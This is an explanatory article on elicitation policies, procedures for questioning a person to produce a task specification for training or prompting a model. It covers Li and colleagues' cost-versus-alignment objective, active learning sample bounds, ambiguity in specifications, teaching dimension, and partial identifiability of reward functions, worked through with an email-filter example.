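# Elicitation policies: extracting a task specification from a person before a model is trained

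## What is an elicitation policy?

An elicitation policy is a procedure for questioning a person about a task and turning the answers into a specification, which a learning algorithm uses to produce a model that does the task the way that person wants. The formulation comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a 2023 preprint that Li, Tamkin and colleagues published in revised form in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The practice predates the name. Decision analysts question clients about what they value before recommending a choice, and software engineers interview customers before writing code. Since the 1990s, researchers in active learning, a branch of machine learning, have studied how an algorithm should pick the examples that a person labels. Li and colleagues gave these practices a common notation, which can be introduced with one of their test cases,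 checking email addresses.

Suppose a woman who runs a small choir's website wants its sign-up form to accept only valid email addresses. She can usually tell at a glance whether a string of characters looks right, so she would accept jsmith@example.com and reject n12z5lFEN4. If someone asks her for the rule, she will give a short one, such as a name, an "at" sign, a domain and a familiar ending. That rule does not cover the plus sign in jane+choir@example.com, two dots in a row, or an address in Cyrillic letters.

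The choir's organiser also cannot look the rule up, because the published rules conflict. RFC 5322, the internet standard for the format of email messages, permits some odd-looking addresses if the part before the "at" sign is in quotation marks. A Firefox user once cited that standard in asking Mozilla, the browser's maker, to accept an address. The reply on the bug tracker pointed to the standard for web pages, which describes its own, narrower rule as "a willful violation of RFC 5322". Some mail providers allow even fewer characters. The organiser may also prefer to reject a legal but bizarre address because it is probably a typing error, and even a single agreed standard would not settle that.

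Li and colleagues write her task as a function f that maps each input x (here a string of characters) to an output y (accept or reject). A task belongs to one user, so a neighbour who would accept the bizarre address has a different f, even though both tasks are in the same domain, email validation. H_f is the human user whose preferences f represents. A procedure has no direct access to f and can only ask H_f questions.

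H_f can also describe f incorrectly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted user@domain.edu. Their evaluation treats the later judgement as correct. So f is defined by the person's decisions on specific cases, and her general statements are sometimes poor evidence of it.

The elicitation policy, E, is the procedure that questions the person. The word "policy" comes from the theory of sequential decisions, where it means a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. With the choir's organiser, E might first ask whether an address needs a dot after the "at" sign. If she says yes, E can skip admin@example and ask about unusual endings or accented letters instead. When E stops, it outputs a specification, s. In the simplest case, E is a single fixed instruction, such as "label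 a hundred addresses" or "write a paragraph", so ordinary labelled datasets and prompts count as specifications too.

In the interviews that Li and colleagues ran, s was the whole transcript of questions and answers. Other designs add a step. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a short description of a programming task and breaks the task down into its purpose, its assumptions, the evidence in the description and the decisions still open. The agent then asks a limited number of questions, for instance about boundary cases, and writes a new description in plain language. A separate model then translates the new description into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, so the user's answers reach that model only through the agent's summary of them.

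Finally, a learner takes s and produces a model, written f̂(s), that estimates f. The learner's only information about this particular user is s. If the organiser accepts Cyrillic addresses but s contains nothing relevant to them, the learner has to guess, and its guess will reflect what people usually want.

### The objective

Li and colleagues ask two things of a specification: that it be easy for the person to produce, and that it lead to a model that behaves as the person would. They combine the two in one quantity, which a good policy makes as small as possible on average over users:

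α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))

C(s) is the effort the specification takes from the user, for example the number of words she typed. A(f, f̂(s)) is the disagreement between the user and the model. Li and colleagues suggest measuring it as the average over inputs x of the distance between f(x) and f̂(x). For a filter that only accepts or rejects, this is the share of addresses on which the filter and the user differ. The weights α and β set how much effort counts relative to disagreement. Both terms are averaged over the population of users, because a policy has to serve people whose tasks are not known in advance, and over the specifications E may produce with each user, because the same interview can go differently each time.

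The order above follows the formula in the published paper, which attaches α to cost and β to alignment. The paper's description of the objective in words reverses the two letters, whereas the preprint by Li and colleagues attaches α to cost in both places. A stands for alignment but measures distance, so a lower value is better.

Counting typed words understates a person's effort when a one-word answer takes a minute of hard thought. The alternative is to assign a penalty to each question, as *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) does in its model of a system that questions a user and then makes a decision on her behalf. The penalty reflects mental burden, time and whatever else makes the question hard to answer. It is on the same scale as the value of the final outcome, which runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In one experiment the penalty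 is 0.08 per question, so thirteen questions would outweigh the whole difference between the worst outcome and the best. In another, on bidding in auctions, it is 0.01, so the system can ask more questions.

A depends on which inputs are averaged. Hardly anyone who joins a choir has an email address with a quoted space in it, so a filter that gets such addresses wrong would be almost as accurate on the real form. Li and colleagues tested their email models on 54 strings written to probe unusual requirements, such as special characters and foreign scripts. Odd cases count for far more in a set like that than in daily use. A policy that does well on one population of inputs may therefore waste the user's time on another. Similarly, Boutilier notes that a system can usually find the best decision without knowing the user's preferences in full, and can safely ignore information whose benefit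 doesn't justify the effort of getting it.

### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers to show how the weights determine the choice between policies. If we measure C in minutes of the user's time and set α to 1, the total is also in minutes, and β is the number of minutes a user would give up to avoid a filter that is wrong about every address. A short policy takes two minutes and leaves a disagreement of 0.12, meaning the filter and the user differ on 12 out of 100 addresses. A long policy takes ten minutes and reduces the disagreement to 0.04.

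The choir gets only a few sign-ups a month, and a wrong rejection leads to little more than an apologetic message, so we set β to 25. The short policy then scores 2 + 25 × 0.12 = 5 and the long one 10 + 25 × 0.04 = 11, so the short interview is better. For a shop that loses a customer with each wrong rejection, we set β to 200. The short policy now scores 2 + 24 = 26 and the long one 10 + 8 = 18, so the long interview is better. The two policies score the same at β = 100, where the eight extra minutes are offset by the 0.08 drop in disagreement, since 100 × 0.08 = 8. Only the ratio of β to α affects the ranking, because doubling both doubles every score.

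β should often be large because the user sits through the interview once, whereas the model's errors recur for as long as it is in use. A filter that will process a million addresses justifies a longer interview than one that will process forty, even if the two users have identical tastes.

The averages in this example can also hide a difference between users. Suppose that half of them have conventional rules, which two minutes are enough to pin down to a disagreement of 0.04. The other half have unusual rules and stand at 0.20 after two minutes, and at 0.04 only after ten. The average after two minutes is then 0.12, as before. A policy that can tell from the early answers which kind of user it is dealing with can stop after two minutes for the first half and carry on for the second:

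| Policy | Average C (minutes) | Average A | Total at β = 25 | Total at β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for everyone | 2 | 0.12 | 5 | 26 |
| Ten minutes for everyone | 10 | 0.04 | 11 | 18 |
| Two minutes, then eight more for users with unusual rules | 6 | 0.04 | 7 | 14 |

The flexible policy is better than the long one at any weights because it reaches the same agreement with less effort. It is still worse than the short one at the choir's β of 25, where even well-chosen extra questions are not worth the time.

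Li and colleagues did not have to choose α and β because their trial, with 388 participants, gave every procedure the same five minutes and compared how well the resulting models agreed with the users. This design can rank procedures at five minutes, but it cannot show whether a given user should have stopped at two. Their policies instructed a language model to produce the most informative next question, without computing the objective, and Li and colleagues list the lack of explicit optimisation as a limitation. The formula can therefore be used to judge a policy, but it does not specify how to build a good one.

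### Two senses of training

The phrase "before a model is trained" covers two things that a learner may do with s. In the older sense, training means that an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match the specification. For the choir's filter, s might be a few hundred labelled addresses and f̂(s) a small classifier fitted to them. In the newer sense, the weights stay fixed. A language model already trained on a large body of text receives s as part of its input, together with a new address, and returns a judgement. Machine-learning researchers call this conditioning the model on s, and it is how a prompt works.

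The framework covers both conditioning a model on the transcript and training one on it, but Li and colleagues tested only conditioning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as both interviewer and learner, giving it the transcript with each test case and asking for the probability that the user would say yes. Even when participants only labelled example articles, GPT-4 received the labels as text and was not trained on them. The results are therefore evidence about how a transcript affects a model that can already read and roughly recognise an email address. They do not show that the same transcript would be enough to train a new model.

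The two senses also differ in how hard a mistake is to fix. If the organiser finds that her filter rejects .edu addresses, and the filter is a language model prompted with her transcript, she can add a sentence to the transcript and try again. If the filter is a fitted classifier, somebody has to correct the labels and refit it. Refitting takes seconds for a small classifier and can take weeks for a large model, so getting s right beforehand matters more the longer training takes.

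Another source of confusion is that the policy may itself be trained. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses "elicitation policies" to mean a chatbot's question-asking behaviour. Its method trains this behaviour by rewarding each question for the information it brings in and for what it adds to the value of the final answer. This training happens before any particular user arrives. Only the training of f̂(s), the model that will do the user's task, has to wait for the specification.

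### What "elicitation" means here

An elicitation policy draws information out of a person. In AI safety, "elicitation" also commonly refers to drawing information out of a model, as in capability elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows but does not state).

Even when the source is a person, writers disagree about how much of the information exists before the questioning begins. Boutilier defines preference elicitation as extracting the necessary information from a user, and his model assumes that the user's preferences stay the same throughout the questioning. *YIELD* (2026), which trains language models as interviewers, likewise assumes that the respondent has knowledge, opinions or preferences that the interviewer cannot observe. Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software should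 do, tend to think that some requirements take shape only during the conversation, which is why they speak of eliciting requirements rather than collecting them.

The choir's organiser may never have thought about Cyrillic addresses before being asked. Li and colleagues' notation assumes that f already had a value there. If the question instead created the preference, two policies could leave the same person with two different tasks, and comparing the policies' A values would no longer measure both against the same target. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the test answers of participants interviewed by a language model with those of participants who had only written a description. The proportions answering yes were similar in both groups. This is somewhat reassuring, though group averages would miss changes in opposite directions for different people.

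## How does eliciting a specification differ from gathering data?

Gathering data is a form of elicitation, since telling the choir's organiser to label a hundred addresses counts as a policy E. The policy is trivial because it makes a single request that would be the same for any user. Li and colleagues class both prompting and ordinary supervised learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to labelled examples, as trivial policies.

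The formal definition therefore doesn't separate the two activities. In practice they differ in who picks the questions, whether a question depends on earlier answers, what answers the user may give, and whether anyone takes her time into account.

### Four kinds of procedure

Li and colleagues classify procedures along two axes. The first is whether the requests are fixed in advance (passive) or each question can depend on the answers so far (interactive). The second is whether the person can only label particular cases (example-based) or can make any statement in words (free-form).

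| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | Supervised learning | Active learning |
| Free-form | Prompting | Generative elicitation |

In active learning, somebody first collects a pool of unlabelled cases, such as the addresses from last year's sign-ups. An algorithm picks the case whose label should be most informative, the user labels it, and the algorithm picks again. In generative elicitation, a language model writes the questions itself, based on the conversation so far. Li and colleagues tried three versions, in which the model invented borderline cases, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Participants could add whatever they liked to any answer, so even the version with invented cases allowed free-form answers as well as labels. For example, the organiser could reply "no, because of the two dots".

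Procedures do not always fit neatly into one category. In the active-learning arm of their trial, Li and colleagues grouped news articles into 15 clusters by similarity and asked about one article from each cluster in turn, regardless of the participant's earlier answers. By their own definition, this was closer to a passive procedure with a well-spread sample, so it is weak evidence on what adaptive choice adds to labelling.

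The two axes also leave out who chooses the cases. If the organiser makes up a hundred addresses, she will probably type familiar ones and forget Cyrillic ones. If a developer samples a hundred at random from the sign-up log, odd addresses will appear about as often as they do in real use. Both procedures are passive and example-based, but they produce different specifications.

The axes also don't cover the user's effort or who benefits from it. In *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*, Padmakumar and Mooney (2020) trained a shopping assistant on simulated conversations in which it had to find the one garment a customer had in mind. The assistant could ask whether she wanted a pink one, which narrowed down her request. It could also show her another item and ask whether she would call it sleeveless, which might only help it recognise sleeveless clothes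 for later customers. It received a large reward for a correct final guess, a large penalty for a wrong one, and a small penalty for every question. Her answer about pink is part of her own specification, while the time she spends on the sleeveless question may only produce data that helps other people.

### Finding a cutoff

A task with a single unknown number shows how much each of these differences matters. Suppose the organiser wants a program that picks backing tracks for rehearsals, and every track has a speed between 0 (slowest) and 1 (fastest). She accepts tracks up to a cutoff speed and rejects anything faster. She can judge a track by listening to it, and the developer wants to find an interval 0.01 wide that contains her cutoff.

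The developer could play tracks for her at random speeds. After n labels, the cutoff lies somewhere between the fastest track she has accepted and the slowest she has rejected. Each of these is about 1/n from the cutoff on average, so the gap between them averages 2/n, or 0.01 after 200 labels. But with 200 labels there is still about a 40% chance that the gap is wider than 0.01, and getting that chance down to 5% takes about 475 labels.

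A fixed grid removes the dependence on chance. Tracks at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 divide the scale into 100 intervals of the right width, so 99 labels are always enough.

Repeated halving takes seven labels. The developer plays a track at 0.5. If she accepts it, the cutoff is higher and the next track is at 0.75; if she rejects it, the next is at 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after seven answers it is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. The grid and the halving use the same kind of answer, and the developer chooses the tracks in both, so the drop from 99 labels to 7 comes entirely from letting each question depend on the previous answers. The advantage grows with precision, and finding the cutoff to within 0.0001 takes 9,999 labels on a grid but 14 by halving.

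The developer might also ask her for the number. If she knows it, one answer is enough. If she says "about 0.6" and he takes this to mean between 0.55 and 0.65, he can find the number in four halvings. He should also play the tracks at 0.55 and 0.65, in case she is mistaken. That makes one question and six labels, which is no shorter than halving from the start.

Dasgupta uses the cutoff as his opening example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. If the model may be wrong on a share ε of inputs, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number needed with halving grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

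Seven labels can settle every speed on the scale only because the learner assumes a single cutoff. Suppose the organiser's limit is 0.6, but she also rejects anything below 0.2 because it drags. Halving would start at 0.5, move up to 0.75 and close in on 0.6, so she would never hear the tracks below 0.2, and the finished program would accept them all. The grid would have exposed the problem with 19 rejections at the bottom of the scale. The labels that seem wasted in a broad dataset therefore provide a check on the learner's assumptions. They may also be more useful if somebody later fits a different kind of model.

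Wrong answers do more damage under halving too. If the organiser misjudges one track and then answers correctly, the search ends beside the track she misjudged. Her mistake does little harm if that track is close to her true limit, but it can ruin the result if it is the opening track. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each track, she judges all seven correctly only 70% of the time. On the grid, a single wrong label usually stands out against its neighbours. Dasgupta's analysis assumes error-free labels. Langford and his colleagues later presented A² ("agnostic active"), an algorithm that tolerates arbitrary errors, and proved that it keeps the logarithmic growth in several settings, including cutoffs.

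### When adaptive labelling gains little

Now suppose the piece has one right speed, and the organiser accepts only tracks in a band 0.01 wide somewhere on the scale. If we divide the scale into 100 slots, one of which is the band, each rejection eliminates only one slot. Finding the band takes about 50 labels on average and 99 at worst, or 100 if she might reject every track. Halving doesn't help here, because a "no" at 0.5 doesn't tell us whether the band is higher or lower.

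Dasgupta proves that no better strategy exists. Suppose there are N candidate rules, each of which accepts only its own small set of inputs, and none of these sets overlap. Then any method needs at least N labels for some of those rules, however many unlabelled cases are available. The difficulty arises because the band is narrow. If the band is 0.25 wide, random tracks hit it after four tries on average, and repeated halving then finds each edge, using fewer than twenty labels in total.

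Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that this way of counting is too pessimistic, because it includes the labels needed to prove that the answer is good. Their method for a band plays random tracks until the user accepts one, then uses binary search to find each edge. Until she accepts a track, its answer is "reject everything". For a user who does reject everything, that answer is correct before the first question, though confirming it to within ε still takes about 1/ε labels. For a user with a band, the number of labels needed to find a first accepted track depends on the band's width, not on the required precision. Balcan and colleagues prove that, when the labels needed only for confirmation are not counted, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning for a very broad range of problems.

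The result describes what happens as the required precision keeps rising, and it helps the organiser only a little. Random tries need about 100 labels on average to hit a band 0.01 wide, and until one does, the developer cannot tell whether to continue. Meanwhile, his program rejects every track. If speeds are spread evenly, it disagrees with the organiser on only 1% of tracks, so it gets an excellent score on A, the measure of disagreement, even though it never plays any music.

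Changing the form of the answer helps far more than choosing better tracks. If she may say "too fast" or "too slow" instead of "no", each answer shows which side of the band a rejected track is on, and halving works again. The developer can also ask her for one track that she likes. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of request, in which the person looks for an example herself. Starting from one accepted track, the developer can find each edge of the band by halving, which reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The paper's practical example is a filter for hate speech. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but an editor can find some with a simple web search.

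The same approach extends to several separate bands. Beygelzimer and colleagues' algorithm asks the person for a case that every rule still under consideration gets wrong. With three bands and a permitted error of 0.01, it makes at most about ten such requests and also asks for a larger number of ordinary labels. The analysis assumes that the person finds such a case whenever one exists, which is a demanding assumption. Searching can also take her much longer than labelling, so the algorithm uses labels wherever they help.

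### What a sentence settles

A statement in words can cover more cases than a well-chosen example. The rule "Reject anything with two dots in a row" decides an unlimited number of addresses, while a label decides only one. If the organiser rejects a..b@example.com, a learner that sees only the label has to work out whether she objects to the double dot, the short name or the domain. If she also accepts a.b@example.com, the double dot becomes the most likely reason. How the learner generalises from these two labels to all addresses still depends on its assumptions about which rules are plausible, as it did with the cutoff.

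A specification stated in words leaves borderline cases uncertain. "Accept letters from any alphabet" doesn't settle what to do when somebody signs up in Chinese characters, which are not an alphabet. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who says she enjoys reading about tennis, which could mean that she follows the professional circuit or that she wants to improve her own serve. If she labelled a few articles instead, each label would be exact about one article but leave open how far her preference extends, so the labels might not reveal whether she would also enjoy tennis-themed satire.

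A careful label is direct evidence of the task f because it gives f's output for one input. A sentence is only the user's report about f and may be wrong, as one participant's rule about .com endings was. The learner must also be able to interpret language before it can use a sentence. A small classifier fitted to labelled addresses cannot use the remark about two dots until a programmer turns it into a rule or a feature. This is partly why active learning relied on labels for so long, and why free-form elicitation became practical only with language models.

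### Labels chosen by pretrained models

Before their work on free-form questions, Alex Tamkin and Noah Goodman took part in a study of how well labels alone can specify a task. The paper, *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), starts with a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles. The training data do not determine whether it should sort by shape or by colour, but the label of one blue square would. The study tests whether a model's own uncertainty can be used to find such cases.

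The procedure first fits a model to a small set of labelled examples. It then gets labels for the cases in the pool where the model's top answer has the lowest probability, adds them to the set, fits the original model again and repeats. Most of the models were image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels came from existing datasets, so no person answered questions.

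In one of these datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, so a model can score well by looking only at the background. The test pictures break that link. Treeperson has the same structure: the task is to detect people, and 90% of the training pictures with people also contain a building. The other two datasets test models on new conditions, namely different wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and different reviewers (Amazon). Tamkin and colleagues compared uncertain cases with random ones:

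| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels needed to match random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | 9% | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | 2% | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon | 1% | 1.3 times fewer |

The large gain on Waterbirds came mainly from pictures in which the bird and background did not match. The procedure selected these far more often than their share of the pool would predict, though nothing in the data identified them as mismatches. When Tamkin and colleagues varied the share of matching pictures, the procedure's advantage over random selection was largest when mismatches were rarest.

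Without pretraining, the same procedure either did not help or made results worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model separate internal features for things like birds and backgrounds. Their evidence for this is thin. A simple classifier using the model's features identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing. Even pretraining did not always help. On tumour tissue images and satellite photographs, which both differ greatly from ordinary photographs, choosing uncertain cases was no better than choosing random ones, and sometimes worse.

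*Plex* (2022) reports that large pretrained models needed 20 to 30% fewer labels when the procedure picked cases where the two likeliest answers were nearly tied. That is a reduction by a factor of about 1.25 to 1.4, near the lower end of the table and much smaller than the fivefold reduction on Waterbirds.

Two papers from 2026 report weaknesses in the method. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) accept that selecting pictures by uncertainty finds the revealing ones, but argue that adding them to the training set often changes little. Fifty new labels added to 5,000 old ones make up only about 1% of the training data. A large network can also memorise the 50 as exceptions and go on judging birds by their backgrounds. Chew and Wang instead use the new labels to test whether what the model learns from the old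 ones carries over. They report gains of up to 29.9% on the under-represented groups in Waterbirds. Dilution matters less when the starting set is small, as in one of Tamkin and colleagues' analyses, where it held only 40 pictures.

Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, doubt that selecting pictures by uncertainty finds the right ones. A model that has learned to go by the background will be confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, so the procedure will not request a label for that picture. In their simulation with two features, a classifier trained on correlated data was confidently wrong over large regions, and the method requested labels elsewhere. They propose averaging uncertainty over all the pictures from one source, such as a country, and requesting labels from the sources with the highest averages. The models' features may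 explain the disagreement with Tamkin and colleagues. A pretrained model that registers the bird as well as the background has conflicting evidence about a waterbird on land, which makes it less confident.

With language models, the gains from choosing which examples to label have been harder to find. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of responses in which a judge had marked the better one. Choosing the pairs with an uncertainty-based method gave almost no improvement over choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. The main exception was a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when the pairs were random but kept it when they were selected. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and used other models as judges, so the result may not carry over to human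 answers. It does agree with exploratory runs by Li and colleagues, who also used a model in place of the user and found that random, uncertain and varied examples worked about equally well.

The record is probably mixed because the deciding cases are rarer in some pools than in others. In Waterbirds, only one training picture in twenty shows whether the label depends on the bird or the background, so a random sample includes few of them. Oh and colleagues suggest that the responses a language model produces during training are informative enough that training on random pairs works nearly as well as training on selected ones. The organiser's old sign-ups are probably more like Waterbirds, with a plus sign or a Cyrillic name once in several hundred addresses. Careful selection would find those addresses sooner, but if nobody with a Cyrillic name has ever signed up, no method of choosing from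 the pool will lead to a question about such names.

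## What makes a specification adequate for the learning algorithm?

A specification is adequate for a given learner if the model built from it agrees closely enough with the user on the inputs the model will receive. In Li and colleagues' notation, the average disagreement over those inputs, A(f, f̂(s)), must be no larger than some tolerance ε. If the choir's organiser will accept a sign-up form that is wrong about one address in a hundred, ε is 0.01.

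Whether s passes depends on the learner and the inputs as much as on s itself. The note "accept anything a person might really use, but catch typing errors" may be enough for a large language model, but a small classifier fitted to labels cannot use it. A hundred labels from last year's sign-ups may be enough for a choir in Leeds until it starts recruiting in Sofia, where Cyrillic addresses are more likely.

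The objective in Li and colleagues' framework trades disagreement against effort. If a specification is adequate once disagreement is low enough, the natural goal is to reach that threshold with the least effort. The same problem appears in machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who already knows the desired model should pick training data for a learner. In one version, described by Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, the teacher minimizes effort while keeping the learner's error below ε. In another, the teacher minimizes the error within a fixed limit on effort, which resembles the five-minute limit in Li and colleagues' trial.

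### Four ways to fail

Suppose the finished filter rejects an address that the organiser would have accepted. Her wording may have been too loose. She wrote "reject addresses that look fake", meaning random strings of letters, but the learner applied this to throwaway mail services. She may have left out a case, such as an address containing a plus sign. She may also have misstated her own rule, as the participant with the .com rule did. Finally, her specification may be clear and correct but in a form the learner cannot use, such as a sentence given to a classifier that takes only labels.

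Li and colleagues list four difficulties that roughly correspond to these failures. Preferences are hard to put into words, a specification has to anticipate odd cases, people don't fully know what they want, and models may generalise wrongly from what they are given.

A developer can narrow down the cause by considering all the rules compatible with the specification. If they all reject the address, the organiser has misstated what she wants. If they all accept it, the learner is at fault. If they disagree, the specification left the case open, through either loose wording or omission.

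Vague wording is easier to notice than an omission. The organiser may notice that "look fake" is vague when she rereads her text, but nothing in it mentions plus signs. She has to think of them herself, or somebody has to ask about them.

The remedies differ too. A better learner may cope with a sentence that a weaker one could not use, and guess better about cases the text leaves open. It does not help with a misstatement, because it will follow the mistaken instruction more faithfully.

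### Ambiguity as a set of solutions

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) divide a problem statement into requirements, which any solution must meet, and background information, which may make some solutions more attractive than others. The compatible set, H, contains every solution that meets the requirements. The acceptable set, H\*, contains every solution the user would be content with. They call the statement ambiguous if H contains all of H\* and at least one other solution.

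Suppose the possible rules for an email filter differ only in whether they accept plus signs, double dots and Cyrillic letters, which makes eight rules. The organiser wants plus signs accepted and double dots rejected. Nobody with a Cyrillic address will sign up, so either of two rules would suit her. If she has mentioned only plus signs, four rules fit what she has said, and two of them wrongly accept double dots. Once she also says to reject double dots, only the two acceptable rules remain. The specification is then unambiguous, even though it does not single out one rule.

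Suppose she mistakenly says that double dots are fine. The compatible set again shrinks from four rules to two, but she would be content with neither. H no longer contains H\*, so this case falls outside the definition. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume truthful answers. They treat wrong answers and "I don't know" as random noise, which they leave out of their model. Their definition therefore covers loosely worded or incomplete answers but not wrong ones, and a shrinking compatible set does not prove that an interview is going well.

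An ambiguous specification can still be adequate if the learner happens to pick an acceptable solution. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measures how often this happens when a prompt for a language model leaves out a requirement. Accuracy on the omitted requirement fell by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet for 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt met the requirement even when it was unstated. OpenAI's o3-mini met 44.7% of the unstated requirements. For example, models often began with a short summary or avoided special characters by default.

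These guesses varied with the prompt, and when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance worsened almost twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The models in the study are old, and newer ones probably guess more of what people leave out. But a specification that relies on a model's defaults can still become inadequate after an update, even if no one has edited it.

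### Uncertainty in the model

Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that having a language model write the filter ten times and checking whether the results differ measures the model's uncertainty rather than the ambiguity of the specification. Ambiguity depends only on the requirements and on which solutions meet them. A model may produce ten different filters from a perfectly clear text because the rule is too complicated for it, or because it invents details.

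The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose the organiser has not mentioned plus signs and the model writes ten filters that all reject them. Their agreement may only reflect what the model learned in training. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that training on human preferences moves a model's outputs towards what the average person wants, which fails users who want something else. If the organiser's singers do use plus signs, the filter will be wrong, even though the model showed no uncertainty about the ambiguous text. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues raised a similar problem with image classifiers, which can be confident about the pictures they get wrong.

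For this reason, Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all compatible solutions as equally likely when they choose questions, rather than relying on the model's own preferences.

### The learner's assumptions

The compatible set also depends on which rules the learner can represent. Suppose the organiser wants a program that picks rehearsal recordings for the choir's website. Each recording has a loudness between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and she rejects the ones that are too quiet. She labels a recording at 0.61 "no" and one at 0.62 "yes".

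One learner can represent only cutoffs, which are rules that accept every recording at or above a certain loudness. The two labels leave it only one rule, a cutoff at 0.62. Another learner can also represent bands, which add an upper limit to reject very loud recordings that may be distorted. The upper limit could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00, so 39 rules fit the same two labels. A third label at the top of the scale, "1.00 yes", eliminates all but one. A third learner can represent any pattern of yes and no. Even these three labels leave it with 98 undecided levels of loudness, and the organiser would have to label every one.

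In learning theory, a teaching set for a rule is a set of examples that eliminates every other rule the learner is considering. The rule's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) use the example of rules that accept every whole number from 1 to 10 that is at or above a cutoff. Most of these rules need two examples, one immediately on each side of the cutoff. The rule that accepts every number needs only one, because a yes for 1 implies a yes for the rest.

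On a continuous scale, a learner that keeps every compatible cutoff can never narrow them down to one, because there is always a gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Liu and Zhu contrast this with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places its boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. It learns the exact cutoff from two examples at equal distances on either side. They therefore treat the teaching dimension as depending on both the rule and the learning algorithm. A specification can be adequate without teaching the exact cutoff. If the organiser accepts an error of 0.01, a "no" and a "yes" 0.01 apart are enough for either learner.

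Finding a cutoff to that precision by repeated halving took seven labels because the developer did not know where it was at the start. A person who does know can provide the teaching set directly, and Zhu and colleagues argue that she will then do far better than someone who only labels the cases she is shown. But few people would think to offer two nearly identical recordings, so they suggest that the learner should explain what examples it needs. A good pair can be described without knowing the cutoff, so the learner can request the loudest recording she would reject and the quietest she would accept.

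### Correct examples, wrong model

Zhu and colleagues show that correct examples are not always enough, using learners that fit a straight line through zero. Suppose the organiser pays an accompanist £30 an hour and gives the learner one example, "1 hour, £30". Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, finds the correct rate.

Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. With a single example of x hours and y pounds, its estimate is

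xy / (x² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the estimate is 30/2, or £15 an hour. A teacher who knows λ can compensate with a false example. "1 hour, £60" gives 60/2, which is the right rate. So this specification is untrue and yet perfectly adequate for one particular learner.

A teacher who does not know λ cannot teach the exact rate with any finite number of examples, but she can get close with a true example of a longer job. "10 hours, £300" gives 3,000/101, or about £29.70, which is within 1% of the true rate. With ordinary least squares, the same example gives exactly £30. Choosing a better true example is therefore safer here than tailoring a false one to the learner.

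### When several candidates remain

The email example ended with two rules that differed only on Cyrillic addresses. Nobody had such an address, so it didn't matter which rule the learner picked. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out when the choice between reward functions doesn't matter. A reward function scores each step of an agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Reward functions for complicated tasks are hard to write, so researchers often infer them from a person's demonstrations or from her comparisons between two pieces of behaviour.

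Several reward functions usually fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data. Statisticians call the true one "partially identifiable" in that case. If every reward is doubled, for instance, the best behaviour stays the same and a person's demonstrations look no different. Write d(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) for the behaviour it would lead to. Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity is that

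d(R₁) = d(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Any two reward functions that cannot be distinguished using the data must lead to the same behaviour. They find that most of the data sources they study meet this condition if the aim is to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from.

A specification learned from a person's past choices can fail when the environment changes. In an example with invented numbers, the organiser wants a program to learn her preferences from her past bookings and book a room for each rehearsal. In winter the church hall is warm on half the evenings and cold on the other half, while the school is always tolerable. A warm evening in the hall is worth 10 to her, a cold one 0, and the school 4. She books the hall because it is worth 5 on average. Her bookings fit equally well with somebody who values a cold evening at 10 and a warm one at 0, because the average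 is again 5.

In winter, the program books the hall whichever reward function it has inferred, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In summer, the hall is warm nine evenings out of ten, which makes it worth 9 to the organiser but only 1 under the wrong reward function. A program that had inferred the wrong function would then book the school instead.

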